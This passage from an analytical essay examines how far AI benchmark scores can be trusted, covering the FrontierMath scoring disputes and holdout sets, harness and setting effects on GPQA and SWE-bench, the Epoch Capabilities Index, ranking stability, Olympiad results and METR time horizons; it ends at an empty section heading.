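OpenAI had reported 25% for o3 and 32% for the smaller o3-mini, while Epoch AI got about 10% and 11%. Epoch was not involved in OpenAI's runs, so it could only list possible explanations. There are at least four, and they don't apply equally to both models.

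**Model version.** In December 2024, OpenAI tested a prerelease version of o3 that the public could not use. Crouse's *OpenAI's o3* gives this as one cause of the gap between that score and the released o3's. Because the versions differed, a lower score for the released o3 doesn't contradict the earlier one.

**Computing budget.** Glazer attributed the o3-mini gap to OpenAI's much longer reasoning time. Epoch's limit was then only 100,000 tokens per problem.

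Both testers let o3-mini run Python, so access to Python alone can't explain the gap. OpenAI may have had a better harness, such as one that allowed longer calculations. OpenAI described the 32% as the share of problems solved on the first attempt. Glazer still listed majority voting, in which a model answers many times and submits its most common answer, as one of the things that might have raised the score.

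OpenAI may have used the 180 problems that existed in November 2024, while Epoch used the 290 private problems of the later set. A score of 32% on 180 problems is about 58 correct answers. Suppose that Epoch kept all 180 problems in the later set, that ten of the 58 solved problems became public samples, and that o3-mini failed every problem added later. It would still have solved 48 of the 290, or 17%. Epoch measured 11%, so the change of problems can't account for the whole gap.

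For o3 the same calculation gives 35 of 290, or 12%, which is close to Epoch's result, but only if o3 failed all of the more than 100 new problems. That is very unlikely, since it had solved a quarter of the old ones. The change of problems probably contributed to the difference, but the version and the computing budget probably contributed more.

The low scores in Epoch's runs are also some evidence against the most serious suspicion, that OpenAI trained on the answer key. If o3-mini had memorised the answers, it wouldn't have needed long to work them out and should have done well even with Epoch's small budget. This argument doesn't apply to the prerelease o3, which Epoch did not test, and it can't rule out the indirect uses that worried the critics.

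### The holdout set in use

When the dispute began in January 2025, Besiroglu wrote as if a holdout set already existed, but Glazer said Epoch was still developing it. Romer thought the holdout plan was a sham anyway, because OpenAI would receive the statements of the 50 problems without the solutions and could pay other mathematicians to solve them.

Epoch's eventual arrangement partly addresses Romer's objection. Epoch withheld only the solutions in Tiers 1 to 3, so the objection still applies there. It also withheld the statements of the held-out Tier 4 problems, so OpenAI could not give those problems to a mathematician to solve. This arrangement predates the corrections of June 2026. For the corrected Tier 4, Epoch says only that OpenAI has exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark.

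If OpenAI's models had benefited from the company's access, they should do worse on the problems that Epoch held back. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* makes this comparison for GPT-5.2 Pro, and Epoch AI later repeated it for GPT-5.4 Pro:

| Model and tiers | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score on the holdout set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% (5 of 28) | 50% (10 of 20) |
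| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, both models did much better on the problems OpenAI had not seen. Epoch concluded that the first row showed no evidence of over-fitting, which here would mean that the model did unusually well on the problems its developer had seen.

That is correct, but the comparison doesn't rule out an advantage from OpenAI's access. If the two groups of problems were equally hard, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The held-out problems may well be easier, or fewer of them may have had wrong answer keys. Either difference could hide a boost that access gave OpenAI on the other 28 problems. A better check would include models from Anthropic and Google, which never had access. If OpenAI's models led theirs by more on the 28 problems than on the 20 held-out ones, that would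 be a warning sign, even if the two groups differed in difficulty.

On Tiers 1 to 3 the gap goes the other way. GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points lower on the held-out problems, a difference that Epoch AI reports is not statistically significant. Because the holdout set has only 53 problems, the data are consistent with anything from a 4-point advantage on them to a 25-point disadvantage. A holdout set this small could reveal that a model had memorised most of the answers, but it could easily miss a ten-point gain from memorised answers.

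### Who pays Epoch now

Epoch AI promised in January 2025 to tell contributors and the public about sponsors and data access from the start. Its page *Our funding* now lists its donors and larger contracts. Most of the money comes from grants and donations, including $22.7 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. The page lists three collaborations with OpenAI, which are the development of FrontierMath, the 2026 audit of its data and a program to verify solutions to a separate set of open problems. It also lists work with Google DeepMind and xAI to evaluate their models. The page gives dollar amounts for nearly all the grants but for none of the work with AI companies, so readers can't tell how much Epoch depends on the developers it tests. Epoch also holds some semiconductor and AI shares as part of a diversified portfolio.

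OpenAI's involvement in the audit matters because the corrections raised its models' scores. Favouritism is unlikely, because the corrections also raised everyone else's scores, and a competitor's model, Claude Fable 5, led on the corrected set when it came out. Readers can judge this only because Epoch disclosed its relationship with OpenAI and tested rival models.

Sponsored tests can also be informative if the tester publishes inconvenient details. xAI paid for the evaluation of Grok 4 and supplied computing credits, but Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and would have published any result. Grok 4 solved one of the 48 Tier 4 problems. Network errors and timeouts affected eight of its attempts, and Epoch generally marked such attempts wrong. Readers can therefore calculate that the score of 2% might have been as high as 19% if the connection had been reliable and Grok 4 had solved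 all eight.

### The same public test under different conditions

These problems remain even when everyone can read the questions. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 of the GPQA science questions, is about as simple to run as a benchmark can be, since the tester only has to show the model a question with four possible answers. But Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four widely used programs for running it and finds that they differ in their instructions and in their default temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Epoch tried several combinations of these settings on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, differences of this size can arise by chance, and Epoch saw similar variation when it changed nothing.

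Marking rules can matter much more for weak models. Random guessing on GPQA Diamond should give 25%, but Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over sixteen of Epoch AI's runs. Epoch explains that the model often failed to write its answer in the required form, and the marking program gave those answers no credit.

Anthropic reported that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over sixteen runs. Epoch believes the settings differed, but it couldn't identify the cause because developers often don't publish their prompts and temperatures. The case looks similar to the dispute over o3, although anyone can download GPQA Diamond.

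Such gaps seem to be uncommon on this test, though. Epoch AI later took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the published GPQA Diamond scores with its own. GPT-5's were 85.7% and 84.5%, and Grok 4's were 87.5% and 87%. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and the published scores were higher by only 0.7 points on average. This comparison couldn't detect small exaggerations, because Epoch's results were uncertain by two or three points. It does show that developers' scores are usually about right on a test where anyone can repeat the measurement, but they might be less accurate on one where nobody can.

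The harness matters far more when a model has to act and not just answer. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming tasks, a model must navigate a large project, edit files and run code with the tools the harness provides. Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, by up to 15. Both figures exceed the six-point rise in the best published score during the six months before OpenAI abandoned the test.

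Testers can use one standard harness, the software around the model, for every model they test. This makes the comparison fair but may handicap a model that works better with other tools. They can instead give each model the best harness available, which shows more of what it can do, but the score then reflects the quality of the harness as well as the model. Neither choice is wrong, but readers need to know which one the tester made.

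Testers don't always use the same tasks either. OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on 477 of the 500 tasks because of technical difficulties, and Epoch AI uses 484. A model that solves 70% of 477 tasks would score from 67% to 71% on all 500, depending on how many of the missing 23 it solved. This effect is small, but differences between leading models are often no larger.

The company that hosts a model can also affect its score. Epoch AI ran the same open models through different hosting services and found that some cut answers short or returned nothing. One service ignored the setting that controls how long gpt-oss reasons, so the model performed equally well at low, medium and high. Someone who saw only those scores might have concluded that extra reasoning didn't help.

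Developers also change their methods from one release to the next. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* finds that in one table of SWE-bench Verified scores, published with Claude Opus 4.6, only the numbers for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 can be compared with each other. Some of the changes it lists are fairly harmless. For example, Anthropic has switched between averaging five and ten runs on GPQA, which affects how precise a score is but not how high it tends to be.

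Majority voting, by contrast, can raise the score itself. Suppose a model gets the right answer to a problem in 40% of its attempts and gives a different wrong answer each time it fails. With a single attempt, its expected score on that problem is 40%. With 64 attempts and a vote, the right answer will appear about 26 times and each wrong answer once, so the model is practically certain to get full marks. When OpenAI used voting on the AIME, it used 64 attempts for o1 and 8 for o3.

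### A blind test of Google's system

In 2026 Epoch tested Google's AI co-mathematician on Tier 4 under an arrangement that avoids several weaknesses of the o3 announcement. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as a workbench for research mathematicians. A coordinating agent divides a project among other agents, which search the literature, write code, attempt proofs and review each other's work. Most of them run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, an ordinary commercial model. For the test, Google added a mode in which the system receives one question, can't ask for help and must return a single answer within 48 hours.

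Epoch's staff typed in the problems and collected the answers. The developers did not see the problems or watch the system work on them. The system solved 23 of the 48 private problems, or 48%, which was a record at the time. The 23 included three that no previously tested system had solved. Its failures included two that at least one other system had solved.

Unlike OpenAI, Google had no special access to FrontierMath, and Epoch ran the test and marked the answers. Google therefore couldn't practise on the problems beforehand, publish the best of many runs, or choose which problems to count. However, Epoch lists the evaluation among its contracts, so Google paid for it or at least collaborated on it. The problems also passed through Google's system, so outsiders still have to trust that nobody at Google looked at them.

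A blind test also doesn't make the score comparable with the others. Unlike models in Epoch's standard harness, the co-mathematician had no limit on tokens or model calls, and it used Google's tools. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it probably cost more to run than the systems it beat. They compare its 48% with 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone and credit the improvement to parallel lines of work, compulsory reviews and better tools, but some of it may come from more computing.

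Some evidence suggests that extra attempts alone can help a lot. When Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 ten more times on Tier 4, the model solved 38% of the problems at least once, as many as the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro had solved in a single run. The co-mathematician had a harder job because it had to choose one answer to submit. To find out how much the way the co-mathematician is organised contributes, Epoch would have to give Gemini 3.1 Pro the same total budget, let it make repeated attempts and have it choose one answer for each problem.

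The test also took place before the faulty problems were corrected, when a perfect solver could have scored only about 62% on Tier 4. The blind procedure kept Google from influencing the result, but it couldn't reveal those faults.

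## What can be established without seeing the questions

Yang-Hui He compares FrontierMath to a thermometer. Most people who use a thermometer couldn't explain how it works, but they trust it because its readings agree with things they can check, such as water freezing at 0°C or a feverish child having a hot forehead. The comparison points to a serious objection to demanding readable tests. If FrontierMath scores reliably predict how well models do other mathematics, people can use them without understanding a single problem.

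FrontierMath scores have had some predictive success. In late 2024 no model could solve more than 2% of the problems. By the time GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, according to OpenAI, it had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Someone who had only watched the scores rise would have been right to expect something like this. But models improved at almost everything in those two years, so scores on nearly any hard test would have risen too. To use FrontierMath to measure mathematical ability, a reader needs evidence that connects its scores with mathematics in particular.

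### Five kinds of evidence

Exam boards also keep their questions secret, and they still have to convince people that the marks mean something. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a handbook from three American professional associations, divides the evidence for a test's validity into five kinds. A driving test shows what each one involves:

- Content: the test covers what drivers have to do, such as parking and turning at junctions, in sensible proportions.
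- Response process: candidates pass by driving well, not by memorising the examiner's usual route.
- Internal structure: the parts of the test fit together, so that candidates who handle roundabouts well also tend to handle junctions well.
- Relations to other measures: people who pass with few faults have fewer accidents later.
- Consequences: using the test does more good than harm. It might do harm if instructors taught only the test routes.

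With FrontierMath, secrecy blocks some of this evidence but not all of it:

| Kind of evidence | What outsiders can check for FrontierMath |
|---|---|
| Content | The twelve public problems and Epoch's description of the tiers |
| Response process | Models' attempts at the public problems |
| Internal structure | Very little, because Epoch doesn't publish which model solved which private problem |
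| Relations to other measures | Almost everything, because this takes only the scores |
| Consequences | Much of it, because developers and readers use the scores in public |

An anonymous table of results for each problem would be enough to examine the benchmark's internal structure. Content and response process are harder to examine, because someone has to read the problems and the models' work on them.

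The objection about thermometers relies on relations to other measures, which can take several forms. A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with those of other tests of the same ability, discriminant validity if they agree less well with those of tests of different abilities, and predictive validity if they forecast later performance. A mathematics test that agreed equally well with tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge would have convergent validity but little discriminant validity.

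### What test makers usually supply

Few makers of AI benchmarks provide much of this evidence, even when nothing is secret. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) selected 445 papers that each introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The papers came from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers to 2,189, a language model discarded those clearly off the subject, and 29 expert reviewers chose the 445 from the remaining 522.

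About 78% of the 445 papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". Only 53% gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. 35% compared their benchmark with others that test similar abilities, which even the owner of a secret test can do. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

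These figures are approximate. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out FrontierMath and most tests that companies release on their own.

Bean and colleagues also show what reading the questions adds. Contestants take the AIME exam without a calculator, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A model's AIME score therefore wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers, and a reader can notice this only by looking at the problems. The reviewers judged GSM8K, the set of school word problems, to be a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they were more doubtful about using it to test "logical reasoning", since the problems also require reading comprehension.

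BetterBench, an earlier assessment that Anka Reuel and colleagues published in 2024, checked 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices, covering everything from a test's design to its retirement. Most didn't report whether differences in scores were statistically significant, and most didn't make it easy for others to repeat the results. A checklist like this can reveal careless work, but a well-documented test may still measure the wrong thing.

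Developers add another difficulty when they choose which scores to advertise. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) lists every benchmark that eleven developers mentioned when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63% were mentioned by only one developer and 39% for only one model. Developers also used different labels for the same benchmark, and sometimes a single company changed its label between releases.

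The researchers looked more closely at the five most popular tests of what they call "general knowledge application". Their makers claimed to measure knowledge or reasoning in general, but the questions were mostly about science and mathematics. Many of the makers said little about construct validity and presented the scores as signs of progress towards artificial general intelligence. The study covers one year of announcements and leaves out the longer technical documents, where some developers may explain their tests better. Still, if two companies advertise different tests, an outsider can't use those scores to compare their models.

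### One scale for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch's attempt to compare models that have taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, with funding from Google DeepMind. They adapted it from item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who took different exams.

The method gives each model one number for its ability and each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates them with this formula:

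expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises from there. ARC-AGI, the visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model with an ability of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty, so the exponent has a magnitude of about 0.97 (0.21 × 4.6) and the expected score is 72%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so the same model's expected score is 59%. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of ability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

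A computer estimates the abilities and difficulties together by searching for the numbers that best reproduce all the known scores. This works only if enough models have taken the same tests, much as a teacher could compare two classes that sat different exams if some pupils had sat both. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Epoch's own test runs supply much of the overlap that developers' announcements lack.

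The formula doesn't determine where the scale starts or how large a point is. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a range relative to those two. For example, its 90% range for o1-mini is 133 to 138.

FrontierMath fits into this scheme as one of the hardest tests. Epoch AI lists 2025 scores on the original Tiers 1 to 3 next to each model's ability. A difficulty of about 156 and a slope of about 0.18 make the curve pass through the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and the other models then show how well it fits:

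| Model | Ability (ECI) | Score from the curve | Actual FrontierMath score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | 1% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 136 | 3% | 4% |
| o3-mini (high) | 140 | 6% | 11% |
| o4-mini (medium) | 142 | 7% | 19% |
| o3 (high) | 144 | 11% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 146 | 15% | 10% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150 | 25% | 25% |

The curve fits the general rise in scores but is far off for some models. o4-mini scored more than twice what the curve predicts for its ability, and nearly twice as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranks higher on the index.

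OpenAI owns most of the problems, so an outsider might suspect that access to them helped its models o3-mini and o4-mini. But OpenAI's small reasoning models may simply have been better at mathematics than at other things. In the same data, o3-mini scored 77% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems in the style of the AIME, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 69%, although their ECI values are almost equal. Also, o3, another OpenAI model, did no better on FrontierMath than the curve predicts.

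Errors in the answer key can also make a test look harder on the index than it is. Errors in the original version of these tiers capped scores at about 57%. If that ceiling applied to every model equally, GPT-5's 25% would have been about 44% on a sound test. Making the same adjustment to both of the scores that determine the curve lowers FrontierMath's difficulty from about 156 to 151. Unless the fit allowed for the errors, they would then have made the test look harder by a quarter of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the index.

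Ho and colleagues give another reason why the estimated difficulty of new tests is probably too high. When nearly every model scores close to zero, all the data come from the flat bottom of the curve, so the position of its midpoint is a guess.

### What the correlations support

Reducing so many tests to one number makes sense only if models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, which equal 1 when two tests put models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median across pairs of tests was 0.73. If scores follow a bell curve, two tests with that correlation put two models in the same order roughly three times out of four.

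FrontierMath fits this pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, and found one that accounts for about half of it. Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath had a weight of 0.25 in this sum, not far below the highest weight, 0.30 for GPQA Diamond. If FrontierMath scores were mostly noise, they wouldn't move with the others like this.

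FrontierMath scores also predicted models' time horizons well. The research group METR bases a model's time horizon on how long people take to do tasks that the model can do. Ho and colleagues found that FrontierMath scores accounted for 97% of the variation in this measure, on a logarithmic scale, compared with 85% for their combined index and 75% for GPQA Diamond. However, only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and they point out that very high figures are much easier to get with so few models.

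These correlations are probably the best statistical evidence that FrontierMath measures model ability, and they came from the version in which 42% of the problems had errors. The errors lowered all the scores together, so they barely affected the correlations. Someone who relied on correlations alone would have been right to trust the test as a rough guide to which models were better, but could not have learned from them that so many problems had errors.

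Correlations between benchmarks also tend to be higher when the models differ greatly in ability. A model from 2019 will score lower than one from 2025 on almost any test, so including both makes any two tests seem to agree. Epoch AI names FrontierMath as one of the benchmarks where this helps to explain high correlations. The agreement can disappear among models of similar ability. Epoch's 2025 list has nine FrontierMath scores for models with ECI values between 141 and 147, counting different reasoning settings separately. In this group, models with higher ECI values tended, if anything, to score lower on FrontierMath. Nine scores are too few to prove much, but a buyer choosing between two leading models is also comparing models of similar ability.

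Discriminant validity is weaker still. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields in its summary, but reverses the two numbers in its analysis. Either way, mathematics tests agree with programming tests almost as well as with each other, or even better. FrontierMath's agreement with other tests is therefore only weak evidence that it measures mathematics rather than general ability.

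Even "general ability" may overstate what the tests share. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that model size plays a similar role to age. Larger models tend to do better on everything, so a statistical method that looks for a shared ability may mostly find size. Kearns analysed results from a public leaderboard of language models with a method that accounts for size separately. This method removed the dominant factor and predicted scores on unfamiliar tests more accurately than an earlier method.

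The shared factor could also reflect how companies spend their money. In its analysis of "Claudiness", Epoch AI contrasts two possible worlds, "deep" and "contingent". In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the contingent world, the abilities are independent, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. The benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

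The second-largest pattern in the scores is slight evidence for the contingent world. Models at one end did well at operating computers and other practical tasks but worse on visual tests and on FrontierMath Tier 4. The five models nearest that end were all Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on programming, and its models hadn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. By May 2026, when Epoch published *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math*, the gap in mathematics seemed to be narrowing.

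This matters to anyone who uses FrontierMath to gauge a model's general ability. In the deep world, a high score is good evidence that the model will also do well at tasks nobody has tested. In the contingent world, the score predicts success only where developers have put in similar work, and the prediction could fail as soon as a company trained a model for mathematics alone.

### How large is one point?

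Epoch AI wants the index to show how fast AI is improving as well as which model is ahead. It says the absolute values mean nothing by themselves, but the scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The leading models gained 14 points a year after reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

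*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a 2026 essay, disputes that the points are equal in size. The formula determines how much ability each gain in score represents. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, rising from 50% to 73% takes one unit of ability, and so does rising from 88% to 95%. If ability instead rose in a straight line with the score, the first gain would represent more than three times as much ability as the second. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line with flat ends fitted the scores about as well as the curve did, so we can't tell from the data which is right.

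Replacing the curve with another would change the distances between models but mostly preserve their order. It would also leave the overall picture of progress much the same, as the essay acknowledges. The essay's more serious objection is that the tests change along with the models. Many benchmarks released from 2024 onwards test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which the new reasoning models were good at. If the index gave increasing weight to those skills, progress could seem to speed up even if models were improving at a steady rate in every area.

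The essay calls its evidence for this far from conclusive, and the faster progress may well be real. But the index also conflicts with people's impressions. Ho and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 may have improved on GPT-4 about twice as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-3, yet many people found the later step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that frequent releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the improvement less noticeable, or that sparse data made the estimates for the older models unreliable.

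Early thermometers had a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol expand unevenly in different ways as they warm, so a mercury thermometer and an alcohol one could agree at two marked temperatures and still disagree in between. Scientists eventually resolved this by improving their instruments and their theory of heat together. They could also check an instrument against the freezing and boiling points of water, whereas AI testing has few such fixed points.

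### Rankings and absolute scores

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, thinks researchers should expect less from benchmark scores. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, researchers should have locked the test questions away, but they put them on the internet and competed over them for years. Hardt explains that the tests still drove progress because they ranked models reliably, even though the scores themselves were unreliable.

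The main evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. When researchers tested the same programs on other sets of pictures, the percentages changed but the order mostly stayed the same. One group built a set called ImageNot, which matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as possible. They trained the leading designs on it from scratch, and the ranking was the same. The Stanford AIMS Lab calls this kind of benchmark "a bad thermometer and a good compass", meaning that its rankings are more reliable than its percentages.

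FrontierMath seems to fit this description, since its corrected version raised every score and left the order much the same. But this is a weak test of Hardt's idea, because 203 of the 338 problems in the corrected version were already in the old one without known errors. The two versions were bound to agree to a large extent. A better test is to compare FrontierMath with entirely different problems, such as those of OTIS Mock AIME. Epoch AI's 2025 data include scores on both for these nine models, all released within eight months:

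| Model | FrontierMath, original Tiers 1–3 | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27% | 91% |
| GPT-5 mini | 20% | 87% |
| o4-mini | 17% | 82% |
| Grok 4 | 12% | 84% |
| o3-mini | 11% | 77% |
| o3 | 10% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 7% | 69% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3% | 58% |

The percentages on the two tests differ widely, but 30 of the 36 pairs of models are in the same order on both. All the reversals are among the five models in the middle, where a few problems can decide the order. So Hardt's claim holds up fairly well here. A reader who can't see the FrontierMath problems can still learn from the scores that GPT-5 was better at mathematics than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ranking doesn't show whether either model could do the work of a mathematician.

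Hardt is less confident about rankings of language models than about those from the ImageNet years, when everyone trained on the same pictures. Language models train on huge and mostly undisclosed collections of text, so a worse model may rank higher because it had more training relevant to the test. Hardt proposes training every model on the same relevant material just before testing it. To do this for FrontierMath, Epoch would need a large set of similar problems that aren't in the test, and developers would have to let Epoch train their models.

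When many tests are combined into one ranking, adding weak models can change which model leads, a problem Hardt compares to the paradoxes of voting. If model A beats model B on two tests and B beats A on a third, A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. If two weak models are then added, and they finish last on the first two tests but between B and A on the third, A drops to fourth on the third test. A's average rank becomes 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B now leads, although neither model's answers have changed.

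A FrontierMath score can't change in this way, because it doesn't depend on how other models do. The ECI doesn't average ranks, but it estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together, so Epoch AI notes that a model's value may shift slightly when new results for other models come in.

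## Scores that non-specialists can read, and how they mislead

A ranking shows which of two models is better, but most people want to know what the better one can do. Matolcsi wanted to tell friends who organise mathematics contests when cheating was about to get easier, and friends who are mathematicians when they would lose their jobs. FrontierMath scores didn't help him do either, so *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* includes advice on making tests more informative.

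Matolcsi suggested measuring abilities that would obviously matter, such as making biological weapons or doing the work of OpenAI's engineers. He also suggested using jobs and contests that people already know, because most people have some idea of how impressive an Olympiad medallist or a Google programmer is. He wanted scores reported in plain terms, even if the definitions are a little loose, and problems that need so little background that a clever amateur can judge the samples. In mathematics, he wanted models to write proofs.

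He already rated models by school grade, placing o3-mini and o1 at eighth-grade level and o1-preview a year lower. He admitted that such comparisons often confuse knowledge with intelligence. o3-mini could recall theorems that hardly any eighth-grader has heard of, so its grade describes only how well it solves problems.

### An Olympiad medal

The International Mathematical Olympiad fits most of this advice. Its medals are famous, its six problems need only school mathematics, and contestants write proofs. Anyone could also read the problems that Google's and OpenAI's models solved to reach the gold-medal standard in 2025. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) says that official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones, which is true of Google's entry, but OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's proofs.

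Epoch AI still concluded that the medals said little about progress, because of which problems the models had solved. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems, and calls those rated 50 "brutal". His ratings for 2025, with Epoch's descriptions, were:

| Problem | Subject | Rating | How it looks to a person | What the two models did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
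| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | One insight solves it | Solved it with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | A long grind | Ground through it |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | The obvious approach works | Solved it the same way |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Straightforward, with many cases | Solved it the same way |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | The obvious approach works | Solved it |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Needs creativity, abstraction and a long proof | Failed to find the right number |

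Five solved problems were just enough for gold. But the exam had no problems with difficulty ratings between 25 and 50, so it couldn't show where in that range the models' limit lay. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had five or more problems rated 25 or lower. Google had already announced in May that Deep Think solved a problem rated 30 from the American national contest. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which anyone could use, solved the Olympiad problem rated 25 in a test by MathArena, though it had four attempts and chose each answer from 32 candidates.

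Medals can even rank two systems in the wrong order. In 2024, AlphaProof, Google's specialised system for formal proofs, solved a problem rated 40 but reached only the silver-medal standard because it solved just four problems. The 2025 models got gold without solving anything rated above 25. They may well have been better than AlphaProof, but they had no chance to show it on that exam.

Chen's ratings describe difficulty for people, which can differ from difficulty for models, as the easiest problem shows. Problem 1 starts with a triangle of dots, with n dots along each side. The task is to cover all the dots with n lines and find how many of the lines can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side. The edge of the triangle has 3n − 3 dots. A line that doesn't run along a side meets the edge at most twice, so n such lines cover at most 2n of these dots. With four dots to a side, that is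 at most eight of the nine, so at least one line must run along a side. The same is true of every larger triangle. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle with the same number of sunny lines, so repeating this step leaves only the case of three dots to a side to check by hand.

No publicly available model solved this problem in MathArena's test. The gold-medal models did, but they needed paragraphs of algebra for the step where a person can picture removing a side. Epoch's analyst suspects that these models lack anything like human spatial intuition and needed extra reasoning time to work around that lack.

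Epoch does credit the models with one real achievement, producing five proofs without a logical gap when they were allowed only one submission. This was evidence that models could work reliably where no program can check the result. Matolcsi had found that reliability missing in o3-mini.

Matolcsi had warned that even the Olympiad is hard for outsiders to interpret. Someone who has never competed wouldn't know that solving a combinatorics problem is far more impressive for an AI than solving a geometry problem. This difficulty remains even though the problems are public, but Epoch was able to use them to explain it to everyone within weeks.

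Epoch AI suggests testing models in other settings where people already judge one another's work. A model could try to win a short-story contest, publish a law review article or win a best-paper award at a machine-learning conference. These would be familiar achievements with experienced judges, but each would be a single result that could depend as much on that year's competition as on the model.

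### Difficulty in human hours

Most kinds of work have no contest like the Olympiad, but people can be timed on almost any task. METR uses these times to measure a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Matolcsi uses the measure to explain AI progress to his friends, because they can follow the trend without understanding the tasks. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a METR researcher calls it the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive.

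METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The version of the test METR used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks with roughly the same instructions and tools as the models. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts, so successes in one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours. Each model attempts each task six times.

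METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, so what matters is how many times the task length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the formula, which can be written as:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(slope × d))

Here d is the number of doublings it takes to get from the model's horizon to the length of the task. Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.6. An eight-hour task is three doublings longer, so the exponent is 1.8 and the chance of success is about 14%. Other lengths work the same way:

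| Human time for the task | Doublings from the horizon | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | −2 | 77% |
| 30 minutes | −1 | 65% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 | 35% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 23% |
| 8 hours | 3 | 14% |

This "one-hour" model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 18 seconds. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but not 99% ones, because measuring those would require many more tasks, and very short ones. Anyone who needs dependable work can therefore rely on the model only for tasks much shorter than an hour.

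### What the hours don't mean

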